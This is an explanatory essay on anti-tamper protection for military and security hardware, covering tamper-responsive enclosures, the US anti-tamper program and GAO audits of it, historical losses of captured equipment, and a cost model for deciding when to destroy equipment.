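A battery-backed enclosure must be able to detect tampering from the time it leaves the factory. IBM initialized each 4758 as the last step of manufacture, when the device generated its own private key inside the finished package. If IBM had waited until delivery, somebody could have modified the device on the way without triggering an erasure. But early initialization meant that the 4758 had to stay within its safe storage temperature throughout the journey. Manufacturers typically send such modules by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs, because heat and vibration can set off a false alarm.

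The IBM 4765's specified operating range was 10 to 35 °C. A bank's computer room can maintain that, but an unheated aircraft or a vehicle in the desert often cannot. A military version would need sensors that tolerate a wider range, but their cold limit would still have to be high enough to stop an intruder from freezing the memory.

When the battery goes flat, the module loses its keys, and nobody can be sure it is still intact. Losing the keys is the safe way to fail if the equipment is captured, but it means the equipment can't be left in a warehouse for years without maintenance. Obermaier and Immler (2018) point out in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that a circuit running on a small battery must use very little power, while sensitive measurements need more. The designer therefore has to accept either a less sensitive measurement or a shorter battery life.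 For a 1,000 milliamp-hour battery to last five years, the monitoring circuit can draw only about 23 millionths of an amp on average.

After a module erases its secrets, its owner may want to know whether it was attacked or merely got too cold. Smith and Weingart considered this basically impossible to determine, because a captor who takes a module apart can learn everything needed to build a convincing copy, except the erased secrets. They designed a procedure for reviving erased modules, with a warning in the new certificate, but IBM's support team decided not to offer it.

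Every module also needs an outside connection for power and data. An ordinary connector would leave a hole in the mesh, so IBM brought a thin, flexible cable out between the folds of the wrapping. The wrapping and resin trap heat, and because the module has no openings for air, the processor can run only as fast as heat can escape through these layers. A modest processor is enough for a bank's security module, but this heat limit would severely restrict an AI accelerator.

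### Enclosures that work without a battery

Immler and colleagues built a cover that does not need to monitor for tampering while the device is off. It uses a physical unclonable function (PUF), which derives a key from small, random manufacturing variations that even the manufacturer cannot reproduce. Here the variations are in a fine mesh of electrodes inside the cover. The capacitance of each pair of electrodes, which is the amount of charge the pair can hold, differs slightly from one cover to another.

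The cover works as follows:

1. In the factory, a circuit under the cover measures the capacitances and derives a key from them. The device stores some helper data, which it will need to correct small measurement errors, and discards the key.
2. Whenever the device starts, the circuit checks the electrodes for breaks and short circuits.
3. It measures the capacitances again and uses the helper data to rebuild the key.
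4. The device decrypts its sensitive data with the key, checks that nobody has altered the data, and begins monitoring the cover for as long as it is running.

If a captor drills through the cover while the device is off, the capacitances change and the circuit can no longer rebuild the key. The encrypted data remains, but the captor cannot read it. A flat battery or long storage does no harm, because there is no key in memory that needs power.

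Immler and colleagues made the covers with ordinary flexible circuit-board technology, which many companies can supply, whereas IBM's mesh came from a single specialized manufacturer, W. L. Gore. Immler and colleagues' tests of 115 covers included physical attacks and environmental tests, and they found that the results supported the design. But they aimed only for protection comparable to Level 3 and considered only attempts to make holes at least 0.3 mm wide in the mesh.

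A captor can study a switched-off PUF device for as long as they like, because nothing inside will react. The protection then depends on whether the captor can measure the capacitances from outside without changing them. While the device is running, its keys are in memory again, and like the 4758 it must erase them before an attacker can read them. The helper data adds another difficulty, because the device must tolerate changes caused by temperature and ageing but reject those caused by a small hole. *FORTRESS*, a later paper on a battery-free module, credits earlier work with progress on some aspects of these enclosures but treats combining them into a complete device as unfinished.

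A PUF cover could also make emergency destruction much easier, because a crew would not have to find the drive. They could switch the device off and break the cover almost anywhere, and the encrypted data would be unreadable even if every chip survived.

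## What does the US anti-tamper program require, and how well has it been carried out?

The US Defense Department's anti-tamper program is meant to protect irreplaceable secrets in the design and software of weapons that may end up in foreign hands. Weapons hold these secrets in addition to keys, which are mostly what a bank's security module protects.

### Why the program arose

Armed forces copied captured weapons long before weapons contained electronics. In 1915 the Dutch designer Anthony Fokker developed a mechanism that let a machine gun fire through a spinning propeller, which gave German aircraft control of the air. After a German pilot got lost in bad weather, the Allies captured him and his aircraft behind French lines. They soon copied the mechanism and improved on it. *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition* (Huber and Scott, 1999) gives a later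 example from the 1950s, when the Soviet Union obtained the technology of the American AIM-9 air-to-air missile and built a close copy.

Both are cases of reverse engineering, which means finding out how a device works by examining it. By the late 1990s, more American equipment was at risk of this. The US government was encouraging sales of advanced weapons to allies, partly because larger production runs made each unit cheaper. American forces were also deploying abroad much more often than during the Cold War, and they were bound to lose some equipment in battle or by accident.

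Emergency destruction does little to protect exported weapons. The buyer may keep a weapon for decades with no American crew nearby to destroy it, so any protection has to be built in before it leaves the factory. In February 1999 Jacques Gansler, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, signed a memorandum directing the military services to start using anti-tamper techniques.

### Delay as the aim

The Department of Defense's Directive 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), defines anti-tamper as engineering intended to "prevent or delay" the exploitation of critical program information (CPI), the parts of a weapon that give US forces a technical advantage. According to the directive, a captor might use this information to develop countermeasures, copy the technology, or alter the system.

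The department's policy is to "deter, impede, detect, and respond to" exploitation. For example, a coating that ruins a chip when someone scrapes it off impedes a captor, while a tamper-responsive enclosure detects tampering and responds to it. Expecting to ruin the only available specimen may deter a captor from opening it.

The word "prevent" in the definition overstates what auditors thought the techniques could do. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, wrote in *Defense Acquisitions* (2004) that anti-tamper techniques are intended to delay or discourage exploitation and will not prevent it.

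Delay is often enough, because a technical advantage doesn't last forever. Huber and Scott give the example of a custom chip that commercial products will match within three to five years. Expensive protection for it makes little sense, because an enemy will then be able to buy the same performance. They also doubt that a program with a $50 million development budget should spend $10 million to gain five years of protection, but the same sum looks much better if it gains ten years for a larger program.

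Encryption can delay a captor for a very long time. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys. Huber and Scott reproduce a 1997 estimate that breaking a 56-bit key would take 35 hours, a 64-bit key one year and an 80-bit key 70,000 years. Computers have become much faster since then, and the estimate assumes that the captor has to guess the key. Unless someone loads the key before each mission, it is stored in the weapon, and the delay depends on how well the hardware protects it.

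### From identification to testing

Engineers begin by identifying the critical program information (CPI). Under the Department of Defense's Instruction 5200.39, *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), CPI can include software algorithms and specific hardware, both in the weapon itself and in training and maintenance equipment. Such equipment matters because an adversary who cannot capture a missile may still be able to capture its test bench.

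Some of this information is *inherited*, meaning that another program developed it. The department wants similar technology to be protected consistently in every system, a policy it calls horizontal protection. Otherwise, a captor could study a less protected system and use the results against a better protected one. Engineers are therefore supposed to check a department-wide database of the information other programs have identified.

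The program then judges the consequence of losing the system and how exposed the system is. Consequence covers the damage to American military advantage and the time and resources needed to regain it. Exposure is the likelihood that an adversary will obtain the system, which depends mainly on where US or foreign forces will use it. Intelligence agencies also assess which adversaries want the technology and have the skill to exploit it.

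Designers next choose protections and weigh them against cost, schedule, performance, safety and ease of repair. Huber and Scott name only three general types: opaque coatings on chips, self-destructing components, and encryption. Each can also cause problems for the owner. For example, a repair depot cannot safely open a cover if doing so sets off an explosive. Because no technique is foolproof, designers may combine several.

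The program records its choices in an anti-tamper plan, which lists the CPI and the level of protection each item needs. The plan also describes the design, how evaluators will test it and how the program will manage its keys. Evaluators from outside the program then check whether the finished protections meet the requirements. According to AcqNotes' *Anti-Tamper*, a guide to defense acquisition, the program manager prepares and funds the validation plan. If so, the person whose budget and schedule would suffer most from a failed test also pays for the testing.

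The work continues after the weapon enters service. *Critical Program Information Identification*, a presentation by the Pentagon's director for anti-tamper (Woods, 2022), identifies events that should prompt a reassessment, such as a planned export, a known compromise, or commercial technology catching up. Engineers can then strengthen the protections, or remove an item from the list if it no longer gives US forces an advantage.

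### Who is responsible in 2026

| Official or organization | Main anti-tamper duties |
|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Owns the anti-tamper directive |
| Secretary of the Air Force | Issues technical guidance for the whole department, advises on whether each plan is adequate, and confirms before export that a weapon meets the requirements |
| Military services and defense agencies | Identify CPI; design, fund and test the protections |
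| NSA | Recommends techniques and checks that the encryption matches the required level of protection |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Assesses foreign threats to the technology |
| Under Secretary for Policy | Oversees export rules and can change policy toward other countries after a tampering incident |

The directive's main text still gives overall supervision to the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, whose office the department has since split in two. A December 2020 change transferred ownership of the directive to the new research and engineering office.

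In November 2022 Woods told an industry conference that the department was updating the directive, but it had not issued a new edition by August 2026. That month *DoW Issuances*, the official list under the department's new name, the Department of War, still included the 2015 directive, last changed in December 2020. In early September the department also still listed Instruction 5200.39, last changed in October 2020. These listings would not show a reorganization inside one of the responsible offices.

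### An invented radar

This example and its numbers are invented. The United States is developing a radar for fighter aircraft that will fly near hostile territory, and it hopes to sell the radar to allies, so exposure is high. The engineers consider four parts.

| Part | What a captor could do with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Software that distinguishes aircraft from jamming | Build a jammer that defeats the radar | Strongest protection |
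| Transmitter modules | Copy them for its own radars | Protective coating |
| Signal processor | Little, because commercial chips will match it in three years | Not CPI |
| Data link to a missile | Interfere with the missile in flight | Inherited; same protection as in the missile program |

Suppose a captor would need one year to extract the software if it had no protection, and another year to build the jammer. The United States would need four years to develop and install different software. The jammer would be ready after two years, so the radar would be vulnerable for the next two.

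The designers encrypt the software and put the key in a tamper-responsive enclosure. They estimate that extraction will take four years instead of one. The captor's jammer would be ready after five years, one year after the new software, so the protection would have worked even though the captor eventually got the secret.

This calculation assumes that the United States starts work on the day of the loss. If an ally loses a radar and reports it two years late, the new software will be ready after six years, and the radar will be vulnerable for one year.

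The anti-tamper plan also has to cover the training simulator, which runs the same software in an ordinary classroom. Outside evaluators receive a few radars and try to extract the software. If they succeed in eight months when the designers estimated four years, the program has to pay for a new design or accept the risk. Real program managers have had trouble with almost every estimate in this example.

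### What GAO found in 2004

In 2003, GAO collected information from 17 weapon programs and studied six in depth. Twelve of the 17 reported having "critical technologies", the term the anti-tamper policy used at the time. GAO found that program managers often disagreed with other officials about what was critical. One manager listed 400 critical technologies, which an intelligence agency reduced to about 50. Another treated an entire system as one critical technology, and the agency divided it into about 15. Two managers said their systems had none until a Pentagon committee told them to reconsider.

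In another case, two services used the same critical technology, but one of them did not protect it until later. The Air Force office in charge of anti-tamper had only two full-time staff and a budget of about $8 million a year, and it did not know which programs had identified critical technologies.

Anti-tamper protection also cost money that most programs had not budgeted for.

| Program | Cost reported to GAO | Effect on schedule |
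|---|---|---|
| Upgrade with a protected receiver | $31 million, a 10 percent rise in unit cost | None reported |
| Program waiting for separate funding | $56 million, 10 percent of its budget | Work on protection had not begun |
| Contract change for design and testing | $12.5 million, plus perhaps $3,372 per unit | Contributed to a six-month delay |
| Protection of two technologies for export | $87 million, half of it for testing | Might take five years |
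| International program | No estimate yet | 60 days' delay so far |

Most of these figures are estimates by the program offices, and GAO chose the programs partly because they had experience with anti-tamper, so the table does not give a typical cost. The contractor for the $12.5 million change had asked for $35 million, but the program office rejected some of the proposed techniques. This does not show whether the rejected techniques were necessary.

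GAO and Pentagon officials agreed that adding protection late costs more. Huber and Scott had already written in 1999 that adding it to a finished design was extremely expensive. This is probably because a late change may force engineers to redesign and retest parts that already worked. But the Pentagon had not collected cost data systematically, so nobody could compare programs that started work on protection early with those that started late.

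Two programs had trouble with protective coatings. One discovered just before production that its coating caused malfunctions, because the team applying it had not coordinated with the teams working on the rest of the system. The other tried a general-purpose coating, which also caused malfunctions. It asked a national laboratory for help, but the laboratory's solution melted key components. The contractor eventually developed a coating and other protections that worked.

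A third program needed a technique for protecting miniature components, but the technique's expected completion had slipped from 2002 to 2006. The Pentagon let the program use American guards and locked rooms abroad instead. Guards and locked rooms can keep an ally from examining the equipment, but they won't help much if an enemy overruns the site.

### What GAO found in 2008

For GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), auditors interviewed officials from 14 program offices, including structured interviews with seven about how they had applied the policy. By then the Pentagon had created a website, an online course and a searchable list of critical technologies, but the list relied on an older one that was largely out of date. The services still could not agree on what counted as critical program information (CPI). The Navy included software but not hardware, and the Army counted only state-of-the-art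 technologies. One Air Force office spent two years trying different ways to draw up its CPI list.

Intelligence about threats was also slow and inconsistent. One office received assessments that contradicted one another and had to decide which to believe. The Defense Intelligence Agency group that produced such assessments could not complete any for about six months in 2006, and one office waited six to nine months for its assessment. Misjudging the threat can leave a weapon vulnerable or lead its manager to pay for protection it does not need.

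Even managers who knew what to protect often could not tell how much protection was enough. Four of the five programs that had reached this stage had difficulty. The Missile Defense Agency had built a model to help, but the Air Force office and the services found it too long and complicated. One program assumed that following NSA's information security rules would also satisfy the anti-tamper requirement. Those rules may overlap with anti-tamper, but meeting them does not guarantee enough protection against someone who can take the weapon apart.

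The Pentagon acted on some of GAO's advice. In July 2008 it issued a new version of Instruction 5200.39, which called for a database of CPI, better training and early identification. GAO closed three of its five 2004 recommendations because of that instruction and recorded the other two as not implemented. The department had paid for one study of how well the techniques worked but did not monitor their effectiveness continuously, and it never made the business case GAO had asked for to show whether the program had enough staff and money.

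In 2008, GAO's main recommendation was that the department issue department-wide rules on how to carry out the policy. GAO marked this as implemented although the department was still writing the manual, which it expected to finish by October 2013. The department issued the anti-tamper directive in September 2015, more than 16 years after Gansler's memorandum.

### Later evidence

In an assessment dated July 2010, the Department of Defense Inspector General (2016) examined how one Army communications program, the Warfighter Information Network-Tactical, protected its CPI. The inspectors thought the Army had a good way of identifying this information, using expert teams and a specialized protection center. But two years earlier, Army officials had told GAO that what seems to be the same center used an approach that led programs to identify too little CPI. The inspectors also found that the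 Army had not coordinated its protection efforts well, and recommended that the Pentagon develop policy on anti-tamper and other subjects.

This was the first of three planned case studies and covered much more than anti-tamper. GAO's reports remain the most detailed public evidence about how programs apply anti-tamper, but they are 18 and 22 years old, and practice may have improved since then.

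However, Woods presented very similar complaints in 2022 from the National Defense Industrial Association, which represents weapons contractors. The association said that the department had several definitions of CPI, that different chains of command identified it in different ways, and that programs lacked suitable intelligence support. It said identification was often "not accurate, consistent, or repeatable".

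Woods confirmed that the definitions were inconsistent. The 2015 definition focuses on what gives US forces a technical advantage, but instructions from 2013 and 2014 used broader ones, which included anything whose loss could significantly alter a program's direction. He proposed a separate term for the parts of the equipment that a captor could exploit by reverse engineering, to help engineers focus on what they can protect inside a captured machine.

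The contractors also argued that money spent protecting old technology can't be spent on new weapons. They have an interest in selling new weapons, but the argument is sound, and it is consistent with what Huber and Scott said about chips that will soon be outdated. Adding items to the list is safer for an individual manager than removing them, so the department needs clear rules for removal. Woods said a working group was developing them.

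### What secrecy hides

According to Huber and Scott, US policy is to acknowledge that weapons contain anti-tamper techniques but reveal no details. They explain that many of the techniques are "fragile", meaning that they are much easier to defeat if a captor knows how a weapon uses them. Relying on secrecy in this way conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle. It is defensible if the aim is to gain a few years, but the protection may weaken once a captor has opened the first captured weapon.

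Because the techniques and test results are classified, the public cannot judge how long the protections would delay a skilled captor. No public evidence shows how often evaluators defeat a design, what programs do after a failed test, or whether a foreign laboratory has extracted a protected secret. GAO did not name the programs it studied in 2008 or evaluate whether their protection was sufficient. Its reports show that managers had trouble following the process, which makes gaps in protection likely, but a program that handled the process poorly may still have built a strong enclosure.

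Secrecy has also made the process harder. The Navy set up a database so that programs could see which technologies others considered critical, but the Missile Defense Agency would not contribute because its information was classified at a higher level than the database could handle. Officials in the Army program that the inspectors examined also had reservations about the security of shared data. Their caution is understandable, since a list of the most important technologies in American weapons would be extremely useful to an adversary. But without such a list, two programs may protect the same technology differently, and an adversary could then obtain it by capturing the less protected system.

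## What happened when other equipment was abandoned or lost?

The crews of the Pueblo and the EP-3E each had roughly half an hour to destroy the sensitive material they carried. In other cases, the owners had only a few minutes, had as long as two weeks, or had nobody at the scene. The cases also differ in whether the owners could keep the captor away from the equipment while destroying it.

### U-110, May 1941

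On 9 May 1941 the German submarine U-110 was attacking a British convoy south of Iceland when depth charges from the escorts forced it to the surface. The warships opened fire, and the destroyer HMS Bulldog turned to ram it. The captain, Fritz-Julius Lemp, ordered his crew off. They used the few minutes they had to get out, because they expected the submarine to sink with its secrets aboard.

The German navy printed important codebooks in water-soluble ink so that the sea would erase them if a vessel sank, but U-110 stayed afloat. Accounts differ on whether the scuttling charges failed or the crew never set them. By several accounts, its commander, Lemp, saw from the water that it wasn't sinking and tried to swim back, but he did not survive.

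Bulldog's captain decided to capture the submarine instead of ramming her. A boarding party under Sub-Lieutenant David Balme spent several hours passing books and equipment out of the submarine. They recovered an Enigma cipher machine, the codebook for short signals such as sighting reports, and the settings for messages that only officers were meant to read.

The capture of U-110 was one of several that together helped British codebreakers read German naval messages quickly that summer. They had already obtained material from the armed trawler Krebs in March and from the weather ship München two days before U-110. Popular accounts often overstate the role of U-110 by crediting it alone with the breakthrough against naval Enigma.

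Germany could have replaced the captured keys and codebooks if it had known about the loss. The British hurried the prisoners below deck so that they would not see the boarding, and the German navy assumed that U-110 had sunk. The British lost the submarine the next day, when it sank while Bulldog was towing it, but the sinking made the secret easier to keep.

### The helicopter at Abbottabad, May 2011

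On 2 May 2011, American special forces raided Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. One of their helicopters lost lift and came down inside the compound with its tail across the outer wall. The raiders were on the ground for about 40 minutes and blew up the helicopter before they left. The explosion and fire destroyed most of the main body, but the tail survived largely intact on the far side of the wall.

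Photographs of the wreckage circulated within hours. The tail rotor had an unusual cover, and the surfaces around it did not match any known version of the Black Hawk. Outside experts concluded that the designers had tried to reduce noise and radar reflections. The United States had never acknowledged having such a helicopter, so the photographs revealed its existence even to countries with no access to the wreckage.

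Pakistan returned the wreckage about three weeks later. That August, the *Financial Times* and the *New York Times* reported claims by unnamed sources that Pakistan had let Chinese engineers photograph the tail and take samples of its surface. Pakistan denied this. Samples would have been useful because a laboratory might learn from them what the coating was made of, which nobody can tell from a photograph. Pakistan had time to give the engineers access, but the public evidence does not establish that it did.

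### The RQ-170, December 2011

In early December 2011 Iran announced that it had captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American reconnaissance drone whose tailless flying-wing shape makes it harder to detect by radar. A few days later Iranian television showed the aircraft, apparently almost whole, with banners hiding its underside. President Barack Obama confirmed that the United States had asked for it back, but Iran refused.

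The drone had no crew to destroy anything, and the public does not know whether it could erase its own data. Unnamed officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that the United States had considered sending a team to recover or destroy the aircraft, or bombing it, but decided the risk was too great. Iran could therefore study the drone for as long as it liked.

Iran said that its electronic warfare specialists had taken control of the drone. An unnamed Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that they had jammed the link to its operators, which put it on autopilot, and then sent false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran while its instruments showed it at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction.

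In 2012 researchers at the University of Texas used false GPS signals to divert a small helicopter drone, but that drone relied on civilian GPS. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to forge. Iran has not released recordings or other technical evidence that would let outsiders check its account. The aircraft's good condition does not prove a takeover, because an autopilot might also bring a drone down fairly gently after a fault. The Aviationist (2026) still presents the takeover only as Iran's claim.

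Iran also claimed to have decoded the drone's data. In April 2012 an Iranian general, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, listed dates on which he said the drone had been in California and Afghanistan, and said it had flown over bin Laden's compound two weeks before the raid. In 2013 Iranian television broadcast aerial footage that it attributed to the drone. Neither the dates nor the footage would prove that Iran had broken any encryption. Even if the dates are right, they could have come from maintenance labels or unencrypted logs. If the footage is genuine, Iran could read some stored video, but the drone may not have encrypted it.

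Iran's later aircraft are better evidence of what it gained. It displayed a copy of the RQ-170 in 2014 and later flew smaller drones of similar shape. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, and Israeli officials said its design was based on the RQ-170. Iran very probably copied the outline, which it could measure on the captured aircraft. The resemblance does not show whether Iran could also reproduce the sensors, the radar-absorbing materials or the communications equipment.

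### Kabul airport, August 2021

American forces had about two weeks at Kabul airport, from the Taliban's arrival in the city on 15 August 2021 to the last American flight on 30 August. They controlled the airfield throughout, but were also evacuating more than 120,000 people.

General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, said that his troops had disabled 73 aircraft, up to 70 mine-resistant vehicles and 27 Humvees. Many of the aircraft were already unfit to fly. Photographs show complete airframes with smashed cockpits, so the troops evidently did not blow everything up. Explosions would have been dangerous on a crowded airfield that they still needed. They kept using the guns that protected the airport from rockets until just before they left, and disabled those last.

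Most of this equipment held few secrets, so the main aim was to stop the Taliban from using it. McKenzie said the aircraft would never fly again. That is hard to verify because mechanics can combine parts from several broken helicopters. The Taliban have since flown American-made helicopters, including a Black Hawk that crashed in Kabul in September 2022, and say they have repaired damaged aircraft. But the Afghan air force also left aircraft elsewhere, and the public evidence does not show that any of the 73 flew again.

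The Taliban gained far more equipment outside the airport. The Pentagon later estimated that about $7 billion of the equipment it had given to Afghan forces was still in the country when the government fell. The $85 billion figure some politicians have cited for the loss is close to everything the United States spent on the Afghan forces over two decades, including salaries and training.

### Six aircraft near Isfahan, April 2026

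On 3 April 2026, Iran shot down an American F-15E fighter. American forces rescued the pilot the same day and the second crew member on 5 April, and destroyed six of their own aircraft during the second rescue. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the six as two MC-130J transports and four AH-6 Little Bird helicopters.

The two transports had brought troops and helicopters to a farm south of Isfahan, about 200 miles from the coast, and could not take off again. An unnamed US official blamed a mechanical failure (Stewart, Ali and Pamuk, 2026, *How a perilous US rescue mission in Iran nearly went off course*). President Donald Trump said the next day that the aircraft had stuck in wet, sandy soil (Altman and Newdick, 2026, *Everything We Now Know About The Operation To Rescue The F-15E WSO*). Slayton (2026), in *Air Force colonel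 recounts 'Dude 44' rescue that put almost 100 troops*, also gives deep sand as the cause. Soft ground seems more likely because it could easily trap both aircraft, whereas two simultaneous mechanical failures would be a coincidence.

The troops waited "a couple of tense hours" for smaller aircraft to collect them, while American forces jammed electronics and bombed nearby roads to keep people away. This gave the troops more time than the EP-3E's crew had, and more protection than the Pueblo's. They could not save the Little Birds because, according to Altman and Newdick, the replacement aircraft could not carry them.

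Reports differ on how American forces destroyed the two transports, though both accounts may be true. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) includes them among disabled aircraft that American forces bombed from the air. According to NDTV's *US Military Blew Up Its $100 Million Aircraft In Iran. Here's Why*, a regional intelligence official told the Associated Press that the troops blew them up.

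Hindustan Times' *US destroys two of its own aircraft to pull off Iran rescue* quotes an Iranian military spokesman who said that two C-130s and two Black Hawks had been "downed south of Isfahan". Iran's joint command later said that the United States had bombed its own aircraft to save Trump from embarrassment. This second account matches the American one except for the motive.

Images of the site show burned-out transports and what appear to be two Little Bird helicopters. TWZ's *Night Stalker AH-6 Little Bird Helicopters Destroyed At Forward Landing Site* said the images looked authentic but cautioned that this assessment could change. Iranian media showed a scorched sphere and identified it as a turret from LAIRCM, a system that points a laser at an approaching heat-seeking missile to confuse it. A captor who understood the laser's signals might be able to design missiles that ignore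 them.

Defence Security Asia's *Iran Claims It Captured Secret U.S. LAIRCM Turret in Isfahan* speculates at length about what Russia and China could learn from the turret, but acknowledges that nobody has independently identified the object. Such a part could plausibly have survived, because the turret is mounted on the outside of the aircraft, where an explosion could throw it clear of the fire. The tail at Abbottabad survived for a similar reason.

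In August 2026 Iran displayed wreckage from the war in underground chambers. The exhibits reportedly included remains of the transports, but The Aviationist could not readily identify them in the published images. A four-bladed propeller in the display probably came from the extended-range version of the MQ-9 Reaper drone, which can stay airborne for up to 34 hours, because the standard Reaper's propeller has three blades. A captor can therefore learn which version of an aircraft the owner has been flying from a part as simple as a propeller.

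### A Reaper that nobody heard about

On 31 August 2025, an MQ-9A Reaper lost engine power over an undisclosed country in or near the Middle East. Its crew, controlling it from South Dakota, glided it for nearly ten minutes and landed it on what looked like an isolated patch of flat land. According to the U.S. Air Force accident report, the sensitive equipment was recovered and the rest of the wreckage was demolished on site.

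Like the RQ-170, the Reaper had no crew aboard to destroy it. But this time American forces, or someone working with them, reached the aircraft before a captor did and removed the most sensitive parts. This is safer than trying to destroy them because it leaves no fragments for a laboratory to examine.

The public learned of the loss of the $23.6 million aircraft almost a year later, from Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026). According to White, the accident report does not describe how the recovery or demolition was carried out, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly the team arrived or whether anyone had reached the drone first.

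Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a similar case in which controllers deliberately crashed an earlier drone on an uninhabited mountainside after its engine failed. The drone and its missile survived mostly intact. An Army team removed the sensitive components and destroyed the rest. This case also became public through an accident investigation.

### Why the record is misleading

When destruction succeeds, the captor has nothing to display and the owner has little reason to talk about it. Failures are more likely to become public, because a government that captures an aircraft often shows it on television. This can make emergency destruction look much less reliable than it is.

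Suppose that owners try to destroy equipment in 100 losses and succeed in 80, a failure rate of 20 percent. If the public hears about one in ten of the successes and three in four of the failures, it will know of 8 successes and 15 failures, and the failure rate will appear to be about 65 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the governments concerned has the real ones.

Some of the worst failures are also missing from the public record, because a captor who can use a secret has reason to hide the capture. Britain did not reveal the capture of U-110 until the late 1950s, and its success against Enigma stayed secret until the 1970s. North Korea kept quiet about the Pueblo's cipher material. The equipment's owner may also not know what a captor has learned, or may classify what it does know. These hidden failures make destruction look *more* reliable than it is, and no public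 evidence shows which bias is larger.

The known cases show how destruction can fail but not how often it does, because even a long list of losses may leave out what happened to the equipment. The Congressional Research Service counts 81 American aircraft reportedly lost or damaged in operations against Iran by early October 2026, including at least 45 Reaper drones, but does not record what happened to the Reapers' wreckage. According to The Aviationist, American forces probably bombed some downed aircraft to destroy surviving electronics.

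### The losses compared

| Loss | Time to act | Method | What survived | What the captor demonstrably gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-110, 1941 | Minutes, under fire | Crew relied on sinking | Cipher machine, codebooks and settings | All of these, while still in use |
| Abbottabad helicopter, 2011 | About 40 minutes | Explosives | Tail | About three weeks with the tail |
| RQ-170, 2011 | Nobody at the scene | None known | Most of the aircraft | The aircraft and, very probably, a shape to copy |
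| Kabul airport, 2021 | About two weeks | Disabling aircraft and vehicles | Airframes and vehicles | Damaged equipment and possible spare parts |
| MQ-9A, 2025 | Not disclosed | Removal of sensitive parts, then demolition | Wreckage | Nothing publicly known |
| Aircraft near Isfahan, 2026 | About two hours | Explosives, bombs or both | Burned wreckage, perhaps a laser turret | Burned wreckage |

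## When should equipment be destroyed, and who or what should decide?

The troops south of Isfahan knew their aircraft could not take off, so they lost nothing by destroying them. But most crews have to decide while they might still get away, so they risk either destroying equipment they would have kept or waiting until the captor has it.

### The destruction threshold

Let *C* be the loss from destroying the equipment needlessly, *L* the loss if a captor obtains the secrets, and *p* the probability that a captor will take the equipment if the crew does nothing. Assume for now that destruction works perfectly and that the crew has only one chance to do it.

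| | A captor would take the equipment | The crew would keep the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy | 0 | *C* |
| Wait | *L* | 0 |

The cost at top left is zero because the owner would lose the hardware either way. On average, destroying costs (1 − *p*)*C* and waiting costs *pL*. Destruction is therefore the better choice when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *C* is 1 and *L* is 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 percent.

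A crew that follows this rule will often seem to have made a mistake. Of 21 crews that destroy their equipment exactly at the threshold, 20 would have kept it if they had waited. If their superiors punish those 20, the next crew will probably wait too long.

Two complications raise the threshold. Destruction may be incomplete, as it was when the Pueblo's crew used hammers. If it prevents only half the loss, the threshold in the example rises to 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 percent. The crew may also need the equipment during the emergency, as the EP-3E's crew needed their radio after landing. If using it for the next few minutes is worth 2, whether or not it is later captured, the threshold becomes (1 + 2)/21, or about 14 percent.

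A crew can wait to decide as long as they still have time to finish destroying the equipment. If destruction takes 20 minutes and the captor needs at least 30 to arrive, the crew can spend ten minutes finding out more. A faster method lets them decide later, with better information. The Pueblo's crew had only slow methods, so to finish in time they would have had to begin before anyone fired, when the surrounding boats might have meant only to harass them.

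A crew under attack cannot tell a 4 percent risk from a 6 percent one, so the threshold is more useful to planners, who can turn it into conditions that the crew will recognize. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on President Kennedy's orders, told the American commander in Turkey to destroy the nuclear missiles there rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission. The commander could follow this order without estimating a probability or contacting Washington first.

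### Erase early, smash late

Erasing keys costs much less than smashing a machine if the owner can reload them. Suppose that 16 of the 20 units of loss come from data that the keys protect, and 4 from the design of the hardware. If reloading the keys costs 0.05, the crew should erase them as soon as the probability of capture passes

0.05 / (0.05 + 16) ≈ 0.3 percent

Once the keys are erased, only the design is still at risk, so smashing the machine makes sense only if the chance of capture is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. The crew can therefore erase the keys at the first serious sign of trouble and keep the hardware until capture looks fairly likely, instead of making one irreversible decision at 5 percent.

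Erasing a device's keys is less disruptive than destroying the device only if new keys can be loaded easily. A device that receives its new keys by radio must keep at least one secret to decrypt them, and a captor may be able to extract it. A device that erases everything is safer, but somebody has to bring the new keys. A patrol that is cut off for a week therefore can't use an erased cipher machine during that time, just as if it had destroyed the machine.

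### What false alarms cost

An automatic device will sometimes destroy its secrets when nobody is attacking it. If an army has 10,000 such devices, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm in any year, it will lose

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 devices a year

Over 20 years that comes to about 200, or 2 percent of the fleet.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how often adversaries capture the devices. With the same costs as before, ten false alarms cost 10 units a year, and each capture that triggers the sensor in time saves 20. The savings cover the cost of false alarms if the sensor protects at least one captured device every two years. At that rate, one alarm in 21 is real, which matches the earlier threshold. If the alarm only erases keys that cost 0.05 units to reload, false alarms cost 0.5 units a year and each successful erasure during a capture saves 16, so one every 32 years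 is enough.

The false-alarm rate is hard to measure. As a rule of thumb, if *n* devices run for a year without a false alarm, the owner can be 95 percent confident that the yearly rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would therefore take 3,000 devices running for a year, or 1,000 for three years, without a false alarm. The average rate also doesn't show whether false alarms would happen together. A bad batch of batteries or an unusually cold night could disable hundreds of devices at once, perhaps all in the same brigade.

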